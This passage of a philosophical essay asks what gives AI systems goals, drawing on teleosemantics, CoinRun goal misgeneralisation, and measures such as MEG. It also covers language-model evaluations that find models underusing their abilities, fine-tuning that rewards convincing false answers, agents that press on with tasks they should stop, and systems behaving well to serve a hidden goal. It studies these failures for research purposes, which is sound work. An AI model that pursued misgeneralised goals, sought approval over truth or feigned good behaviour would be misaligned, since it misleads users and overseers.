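The parameters of a network do affect one another during training, because once one part has learned to remove an error, less error is left to change other parts that might have removed it too. The remaining error is a resource only in a stretched sense, and the parts that change less as a result usually stay in place. Gradient descent on labelled examples looks more like Hebb's rule than like the competition in the kitten's brain.

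Reinforcement learning has a better claim, even when it uses gradient descent to adjust the parameters. Suppose that a game-playing network gives "left" and "right" a score of 0 each, and converts scores to probabilities by the usual formula:

*p*(right) = *e*^(score for right) / (*e*^(score for right) + *e*^(score for left)).

Each move then has a probability of 0.5. The network happens to go right and gets a reward. Training raises the score for "right" to 0.2 and lowers the score for "left" to −0.2, so the probability of going right rises to about 0.6 and that of going left falls to about 0.4. Going right has become more likely at the expense of going left because it led to a reward, much as a rat comes to press a lever more often when pressing it is rewarded. Garson accepts that trial-and-error learning of this sort creates functions in animals.

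AlexNet's probabilities also add up to one, but training raises the probability of "panda" because an engineer supplied that label, whether or not the network had ever produced it.

Requiring a population has odd consequences. Engineers can also train networks by keeping many at once, discarding the worst and making altered copies of the best, which is clearly selection. If this produced exactly the same parameters as gradient descent had produced elsewhere, it would be strange to say that only one of the two identical networks had parts with functions. Garson can avoid the question because his theory is about biological functions, not artefacts. Anyone who extends the theory to machines will probably want to follow Shea, who doesn't make learning depend on a population.

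New functions can also be derived from old ones, as in Ruth Millikan's account. If engineers build a training procedure to produce a network that labels images, then labelling images is the network's function. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly traces a language model's purposes back through gradient descent to the people who designed it, and from them to evolution. This is the easiest way for a network to get a function, but the network's standard of success then comes from the people who made it, as a heat-seeking missile's does.

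### Learning what leads to what

Butlin agrees that having a function is not the same as having a goal, since a heart has a function but isn't an agent. On his account, features of a system have functions if they persist because of their effects, but the whole system has goals only if it learns to produce outputs because of what those outputs make possible later.

He illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that a system called DQN used in 2015 to play Atari video games. The system estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

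*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and *γ* is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards.

Suppose that climbing a ladder earns nothing, but the system has learned to expect 10 points from opening a chest at the top. Its estimate for climbing is still 0, and *γ* is 0.9. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate goes up. In time the system will climb the ladder rather than take a nearby gem that is worth 1 point and leads to no further points, and it will do so because climbing leads to the chest.

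AlexNet can't learn anything like this, since its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner's outputs affect its later inputs, and its learning takes account of these effects. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners have goals and systems like AlexNet don't. A reinforcement learner still counts as an agent after its training ends and its parameters no longer change, because its past learning still explains what it does.

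This difference is real but may be a matter of degree. If an engineer sets *γ* to 0, the next state drops out of the formula and the system learns only which actions bring immediate reward. It has no goals by Butlin's standard. If she sets *γ* to 0.01, it presumably has goals, although it will hardly ever give up immediate reward for later reward.

Butlin's reliance on history also has awkward consequences. If we know what a reinforcement learner does in every situation, we can train a second network to copy it from labelled examples. The copy climbs the ladder whenever the original does, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training was insensitive to what climbing leads to. He likewise accepts that Swampman would not be an agent when he first walked out of the swamp. The copying case is more realistic, because developers often train one model on the outputs of another.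 It would be surprising if a company could remove a system's goals by copying it, without changing its behaviour.

A program that receives the rules of chess and searches ahead for good moves doesn't qualify either, because it hasn't learned anything. Yet it gives up a pawn now to win a queen later. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On that definition, the chess program would plausibly be an agent, and the status of the copy would depend on how it works inside. Butlin replies to such views that neither DQN nor AlexNet does much reasoning in the moment, so we can't tell them apart without looking at their histories. But someone who thinks agency depends on present reasoning could accept that DQN isn't an agent. Butlin has since argued that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of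 their environment can act for reasons, which suggests that he also thinks present workings matter, at least for agency beyond the simplest kind.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for touching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun to test what an agent learns when two possible goals always coincide.

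Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of a game for 200 million time steps. In every level, a coin worth 10 points lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

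The agent sometimes touched the coin on its way, so researchers compared it with a baseline policy that treats the coin as invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the test, its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for the baseline. This small advantage may only reflect skill at not dying or getting stuck, and the agent didn't turn back for a coin it had passed.

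Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The agent had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, even though the part that chooses moves took the agent straight past them. In a test with 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's values.

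What the agent's goal was depends on where we look for it. The last row of the table is an inference from Okrent's formula.

| Where we look | The agent's goal | When it runs past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | Getting the coin | It fails |
| The reward function | Getting the coin | It fails |
| The selected effect | Getting the coin, since this is why running right persisted | Running right no longer does what it is for |
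| The stable target of its behaviour | Going as far right as possible | It succeeds |
| Okrent's formula | None of its own | It fails only by other people's standards |

The people who wrote the game wanted players to get the coin, but Langosco and colleagues were looking for an agent that would miss it. If the agent's goal depends on its designers' intention, we have to decide whose intention that is.

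The reward function distinguishes touching the coin from reaching the end of the level, but that distinction had no effect on training. If a second laboratory gave 10 points for reaching the end instead of for touching the coin, each level stopped at the same moment, and everything else was the same, including the random numbers, the two laboratories would produce networks with identical parameters. If the reward function determined a network's goal, we would have to say that one of these networks has the goal of getting coins and the other has the goal of reaching the end.

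The selected-effects answer has the same consequence, because touching the coin caused the reward in one laboratory and reaching the end caused it in the other. Its defenders already accept this kind of result, since they say that Swampman's heart has no function although it works just like Davidson's. The case is in one way easier than the frog's, because the code settles what caused the reward, whereas nobody can consult a program to see whether selection favoured catching flies or catching dark specks.

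The behaviour seems a better guide to what the agent will do next. But a stable target isn't enough for a goal, or a marble would have the goal of reaching the bottom of its bowl. The agent's goal may also have been the coin, and it may have kept running because it believed the coin was at the end. If we can attribute any beliefs we like to the agent, either goal fits its behaviour.

We can test this explanation as we would test it on an animal. A lion that expects a buffalo at the water hole and doesn't find one will look elsewhere. The agent found no coin at the wall and kept going right. It also chose each move from the current picture alone, with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't have gone back for a coin it remembered. It looks less like a coin-seeker with a false belief than like a rat that has pressed a lever so often that it no longer matters what the lever delivers. (Butlin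 says explicitly that his sense of "goal" isn't the one in which psychologists contrast goals with habits.)

"The agent pursued the wrong goal" combines two claims that are best kept apart. One is that the function of running to the right was to get the coin, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. The other is that the agent guided its movement by something other than the coin, since nothing in its training had given it a reason to use the coin.

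The experiment is old and used a small network that took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. It would be a mistake to infer from the original agent how today's systems behave, but the experiment remains useful because we know exactly what the designers wanted, what earned the reward and what the agent did.

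### What a language model's goal would be

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Developers then usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, and often with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. After training, a user gives the model a request.

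*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the earlier and later stages of training suggest different tasks. The earlier stage, prediction, favours probable continuations, which tend to be sensible only because people mostly write sensible things. If a falsehood is common enough in the training text, prediction will favour it over the truth. The later stage, fine-tuning, tends to select against false or incoherent answers *because* they are false or incoherent.

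This resembles the case of the coin and the end of the level, since probable and true continuations usually coincide and the training signal determines which of them mattered. But the same reasoning makes it doubtful that fine-tuning selects for truth. Raters can reject only what they recognise as false. If a model gives a convincing but wrong answer, they will approve of it, and training will make such answers more likely. Fine-tuning on ratings therefore selects for approval, which coincides with truth to the extent that raters can tell true answers from false ones. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum, training can select for correctness more directly.

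Prediction and fine-tuning may also give the same disposition conflicting functions. Harriet Fagerberg has objected that Garson's theory allows this in the brain, for instance when a system that evolved for pursuing food and sex learns to pursue cocaine. Garson accepts the conclusion and doesn't think it counts against his theory. On such a view, a model that repeats a popular myth might be performing the function it got from prediction while failing to perform the one it got from fine-tuning, and we don't have to decide which function is the real one.

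On Butlin's account, a model that has only learned to predict text has no goals, because during training its outputs never affected its later inputs. It still has none when people use it to write a whole page, even though each word it produces then becomes part of the input for the next. It may have learned to look ahead to likely sentences, but Butlin says this still isn't agency if it does so only to predict the next word better. Reinforcement can give a model goals. If a model learns to ask a clarifying question because the user's reply will help it give a better answer, it has learned to do one thing for the sake of another.

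The user's request seems to be a different sort of candidate for the source of a model's goal. If someone preparing for a debate asks a model for the best case that the earth is flat, the model ought to produce false sentences, and a true account of the earth's shape would be a failure. Millikan's example of a chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever pattern it sits on, suggests how a request could set this standard. If training gave the model a general function of doing what users ask, each new request gives its output a new function.

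The request also resembles a goal in a way that the training signals don't, because it is temporary, like a lion's hunt. Training affects everything a model does, while the task of arguing that the earth is flat lasts only as long as the conversation. So "it predicts text", "it seeks approval" and "it is helping with a debate" aren't necessarily competing answers. They compete only when they would lead to different outputs, for instance if the raters disliked all arguments for false conclusions and the model now writes a weak one.

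None of this makes the goal the model's own. In Okrent's terms, the model has no intrinsic goal that helping with a debate serves, so the purposes of the user and the developers set the standard for its help.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general doubt about applying teleosemantics here. The theory explains what states represent in a system that already makes organised use of them, but not how that organisation arises. In a network with random parameters, no later layer yet uses an earlier one's activity as a sign of anything. If training has to create the use as well as the content, we can't explain the first representations by how the rest of the network was already using them. A teleosemanticist could answer that use develops gradually, and that there need be no first representation, just as there was no first heart. That is plausible for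 content, but it leaves us without a definite point in training at which a model would begin to have a goal.

### Whether the reward is a reward

Okrent argued against Brandom that a creature is rewarded only if it gets something it wants or needs. If he is right, calling a number in a training program a "reward" doesn't make it one. The coin agent, for example, received only pictures of the game. The 10 points went to the procedure that adjusted its parameters, and the agent would have run just as well in the test without any points. It is hard to identify any reward the agent got.

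Machine-learning researchers use "reward" much as behaviourists define it. Okrent rejected that definition because it leaves no room for a reward that fails. Suppose a programmer types a minus sign by mistake, and a chatbot becomes ruder each time users praise it. We naturally say that she meant to reward politeness and punished it. But the mistake is hers, and unlike the girl whom the villagers scolded, the chatbot has no likes or dislikes that the programmer failed to consider.

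The case for calling the number in the program a reward rests on a comparison with animals. Butlin notes that psychologists and neuroscientists now use the same algorithms to explain how people and other animals learn what to value. *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, also stresses that reward is fundamental to this theory of learning. A rat's brain has to register in some way that things have gone better than expected, and the signal that does this is not itself food, any more than the program's number is. If we call the rat's signal a reward because of what it does in learning, we should call the machine's signal a reward too.

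This reply shows that the two have similar mechanisms, but Okrent's point was about what makes the outcome good for the learner. Touching the coin did not benefit the agent, just as reaching the light did not benefit Di Paolo's robots. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin discusses the related question of what a state must be like to represent something as good or bad, or as something to obtain or avoid. A number that only adjusts parameters doesn't obviously do this. The critic's estimates are a better candidate, since they at least distinguish better positions from worse ones, but the agent ran past the position that its critic rated highest.

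In Okrent's sense of "reward", a machine must have wants or needs before anyone can reward it. If the word is just a technical term in reinforcement learning, Okrent's argument doesn't rule out that a machine could acquire goals this way. But we would still have to show that the training produced a want, rather than assume it did because the process is called "reward".

A designer could bring the two senses closer together by making the self-maintaining rescue robot's reward depend on how much fuel it has left. The reward would then rise when the robot got something it arguably needs, and the robot might learn ways of finding fuel that nobody had foreseen. Rewarding it for finding survivors would train it just as effectively, but it would not need the survivors, just as the coin agent did not need the coin.

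## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour and causal structure

We can predict that a rescue robot will drive to the fuel depot even if we haven't decided whether it needs fuel in Okrent's sense. Several AI researchers have defined goals in terms of such predictions, or of what a system would do if circumstances changed. Their definitions don't mention life or a history of selection.

### Agents and devices

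Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting a system. As a *device*, it follows a rule that maps what it senses to what it does. As an *agent*, it has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. If we start by thinking that the two hypotheses are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

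*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / (*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)).

Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire leaves the stone's parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, part of a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

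To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypothesis covered every rule for choosing a direction based on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Their agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. Both hypotheses allowed for occasional lapses. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

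| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the agent hypothesis makes the path *e*^6.85 ≈ 940 times as probable. An observer who starts with even odds should end up 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent, while one who starts out thinking that only one such system in 10,000 is an agent should end up at about 9%. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's starting odds, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

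The result also depends on which agents we consider. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device hypothesis scored 64.49, which was better than the 92.14 of an agent with a fixed goal but worse than the 30.30 of an agent that could change its goal. Turning at walls might also have looked more like an agent's behaviour if staying near walls had been one of the four goals.

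### A mouse on ice

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that if we consider only what a system actually does, we may mistake this sort of luck for a goal. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

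In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it should head right. Suppose an experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Heading left now gives it a 0.7 chance. If the mouse switches to the left because of where the cheese is, it counts as an agent trying to get the cheese. The experimenter could instead keep *q* at its original value and make the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, in which case the mouse should head left to end up on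 the right.

That last change resembles Hershberger's runway, where some chicks could reach a food cup only by walking away from it. Most of these chicks kept chasing the cup, so by this definition they were not agents when approaching food.

The definition is stricter than Okrent's account of what a bacterium does. Okrent's bacterium would have swum right if the sugar had been on the right, but moving the sugar only changes what the bacterium detects. Kenton and colleagues would change the effects of its swimming, for instance by making the sugar recede as the bacterium approaches. A bacterium that can't learn would keep swimming the same way, so it wouldn't meet the definition.

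A thermostat fails the test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the trained policy as one, because its parameters no longer change.

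This makes the definition depend partly on history again. It also leaves unclear whether language models qualify. A model's parameters are fixed after training, but if a user tells the model that the heater now cools the room, it may well stop recommending the heater. It would then be adapting to a change in what its actions do without retraining, so it seems to qualify by itself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition for AI systems and calls it "functional agency", which it contrasts with agency that involves experience.

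In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues depends on how we draw the causal diagram. The diagram needs separate variables for mechanisms, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a side, but nothing determines which variables should count as mechanisms. The same mouse and cheese can be drawn with or without these variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no answer, even though a mouse that usually heads for the cheese seems more goal-directed than one that does so only slightly more often than not.

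### How well a goal predicts what a mouse does

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that comes in degrees. Roughly, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation,

MEG(*π*, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log *m*(*D* | Pa) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

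The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.
- *U* is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to the goal we are considering.
- *D* is a decision, and Σ adds up the results for all the system's decisions.
- Pa stands for the "parents" of *D*, the variables that directly influence it, such as the smell of the cheese.
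- *m* is a model of how the system might behave if it pursued *U* with a certain degree of success. For each degree of success, *m* is the most random policy that achieves it, so that we don't assume anything else about the system.
- *n* is the number of actions available, so 1/*n* is the probability that a random guess gives to each of them.
- E is the average over what the system really does, given *π*.
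- max means that we use whichever *m* predicts the system best.

Suppose that a mouse can run towards some cheese or away from it, and runs towards it with probability 0.8. Let *U* be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The models then have the form

*m*(towards) = *e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *e*^−*β*),

where *β* indicates how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The best prediction comes from *β* = log 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choice is

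0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess gives log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation gives these results for other mice:

| Probability of running towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the bottom row always runs away from the cheese, but it still gets a positive score because its behaviour is as far from random as the first mouse's. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such mice a negative score instead.

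The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, because a long series of well-chosen steps is better evidence of a goal than a single step.

### Whether a language model does its best

A mouse with a poor nose will often run the wrong way and get a low score, however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate what a system can do from how far it uses its abilities. Their measure is

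GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a language model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm by doing its best, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. If 17 cm were the best it could do, its score would be 1, even though a more capable model would build a taller tower.

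The difficulty is finding out how well a model could perform at its best. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could break into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. The models worked in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model had to do | What the researchers tested separately |
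|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it could from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers, as equally as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers too, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia | The same, and building a given arrangement |
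| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of these abilities |

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but they still seemed to fall a little short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

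The models usually failed because they took too few measurements. Each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and averaging *n* readings divides that error by √*n*. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically off by 1 cm, but the average of four is typically off by 0.5 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm for two of them, far too close to tell which was taller. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

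Confusion from the longer conversation doesn't explain the result on its own. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Ability doesn't explain the result either, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

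The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This is a little like devaluing a rat's food pellets, except that the researchers changed the model's prompt rather than any goal it had learned.

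The measure assumes that a model makes more effort on a small task than on a large one. A model that makes equally little effort on both will get the top score. A low score may also be evidence of a competing goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which might lead a model to stop taking measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal saving energy. A lion that gives up a chase after a minute may be just as directed at staying alive as one that runs until it is exhausted.

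### Later evaluations

These models are now old, and the experiments excluded models trained to reason at length before answering because they often made up the environment's replies. More recent work has looked at agents with larger tasks, and sometimes at the opposite fault. *Just Do It!?* (2025) evaluates agents that operate a computer for "blind goal-directedness", which roughly means continuing with a task when something about the situation should have stopped them. It uses another language model as a judge and scores separately whether the agent showed the undesired intention and whether it fully carried it out. This distinction is useful because an agent might fail to delete a folder only because it couldn't find it. But the judge reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so its verdict depends on how accurately that reasoning reflects the agent's intentions.

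*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour tells us less about an AI system's goals as systems become more capable, because a system may behave well as a means to a different goal. It therefore combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the network's internal states. The researchers had a language model navigate a grid to reach a target and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on harder grids, but its performance changed little when the grids were altered without affecting their difficulty or when they contained several goals.

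Such robustness is better evidence than success on one grid. Examining the model's internals might also show whether it represents the target at all. Okasha thinks such representation may be what goal-directed processes have in common. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that merely appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep it stable. This would help exclude a marble, which stores nothing about the bottom of its bowl. But Okrent's wasps may not store such information either, and he thinks they have goals.

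### Marbles and crumbs

A measure of goal-directedness should give a marble in a bowl a low score, but MEG gives it 0.69. The marble always moves towards the bottom, whichever side of the centre it is on. Let *D* be the direction in which it moves (left or right) and *U* be 1 if it reaches the bottom and −1 if it doesn't. The marble is then formally the same as the mouse that always runs towards the cheese, so it gets the same score.

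The other two approaches do better here. Orseau and colleagues can say that physics already predicts the marble, as it does the stone. Kenton and colleagues can ask what would happen if we painted a dot at the bottom of the bowl and then tilted the bowl. The marble would roll downhill as before and miss the dot, so it wasn't trying to reach the dot. It would still reach the new lowest point, but it gets there by the same rule as before, and the definition requires the rule to change. (If we describe its rule as "move right when left of the dot", the rule *has* changed, so we have to choose the description with care.)

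In a more extreme case discussed by MacDermott and colleagues, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. So they say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as where an agent ends up, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. Both approaches are reasonable, but the researcher has to choose the variables or the penalty.

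It is also hard to choose between goals that fit equally well. When the mouse eats the cheese, it drops crumbs, which make ants more likely to come. Suppose that *U* is 1 if ants come and 0 if they don't. Running towards the cheese raises the chance of ants, so for a suitable *β* the new models also give that action a probability of 0.8, and the mouse's MEG is again 0.19. In this simple example, the mouse gets the same score for anything that its running makes more or less likely, such as defecating after the meal, even if the effect is tiny.

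MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. So the ants can never score higher than the cheese, but the two may score the same. Okrent's formula rules out the ants as a goal, but it handles defecation less well.

With more complicated behaviour, the best-scoring goal may not be the one the designers had in mind. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for an agent that had to reach any of four squares in a grid while avoiding a cliff. The agent went to the nearest one. Its score for the designers' goal was 18.9, but an algorithm searching for better-fitting goals found some that scored about 35, because going to those particular squares is harder to do by accident. This resembles the dispute about whether a frog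 snaps at flies or at small dark moving things, except that here we know what the designers wanted.

Researchers could distinguish between some rival goals by changing the environment. Until someone moved the coin, the CoinRun agent would presumably have scored about equally for the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure covers only the conditions in which they observe a system, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might reveal which goals are real.

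### A mouse that always runs the wrong way

A mouse born with its sense of smell reversed would always run away from cheese. We would naturally say that it is trying to find food and failing. But MEG gives it 0.69 for seeking cheese, the same score as a healthy mouse. The version of MEG that allows negative scores gives it −0.69 for seeking cheese and 0.69 for avoiding it, so the mouse looks very good at avoiding cheese.

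Watching an animal in more situations can help us identify its goal, as it does with Hershberger's chicks. A chick that chases a food cup down the looking-glass runway seems to be driving it away, but in an ordinary runway the same chick walks up to the cup and eats. Supposing that it approaches food in order to eat explains both, and its behaviour in the first runway then counts as a mistake. More observation doesn't help with the mouse, because the mouse has run the wrong way all its life. Okrent can still say that it is failing, because mice live by eating and this one will starve.

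The evaluation of language models comes closer to identifying failure, since it distinguishes a model that does badly from one that doesn't try. But the prompt sets the goal, so the standard for failure isn't the model's own. If the researchers had asked for the lowest tower, the same tower would have failed for a different reason.

MacDermott and colleagues don't claim to provide such a standard. They follow Dennett in holding that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure doesn't have to identify what the system is *really* for, and they treat a score as evidence about its goals, relative to the variables they chose. This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to give an AI system access to a bank account. She needs to know what it will do with the money, not whether it could fail by a standard of its own.

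*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. The conclusion seems too strong. The researcher chooses which variables to measure and which goals to compare, so she may leave out the right goal. But once she has chosen, it isn't up to her which of those goals predicts the system better.

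Okrent needs more than a measure of how well goals predict behaviour, because an animal can fail at a goal that doesn't help us predict what it does. Suppose a lion has a brain disease and walks in circles all day. Like the triangle that ran in circles, she is easier to predict as a device than as an agent, and no goal helps us predict her next step. Yet she is starving, and on Okrent's account she is failing at what lions do to stay alive. The language model that stops measuring its blocks too soon is easier to describe as having a goal than she is, but only the people who asked for a tall tower have reason to mind when it comes out too short.
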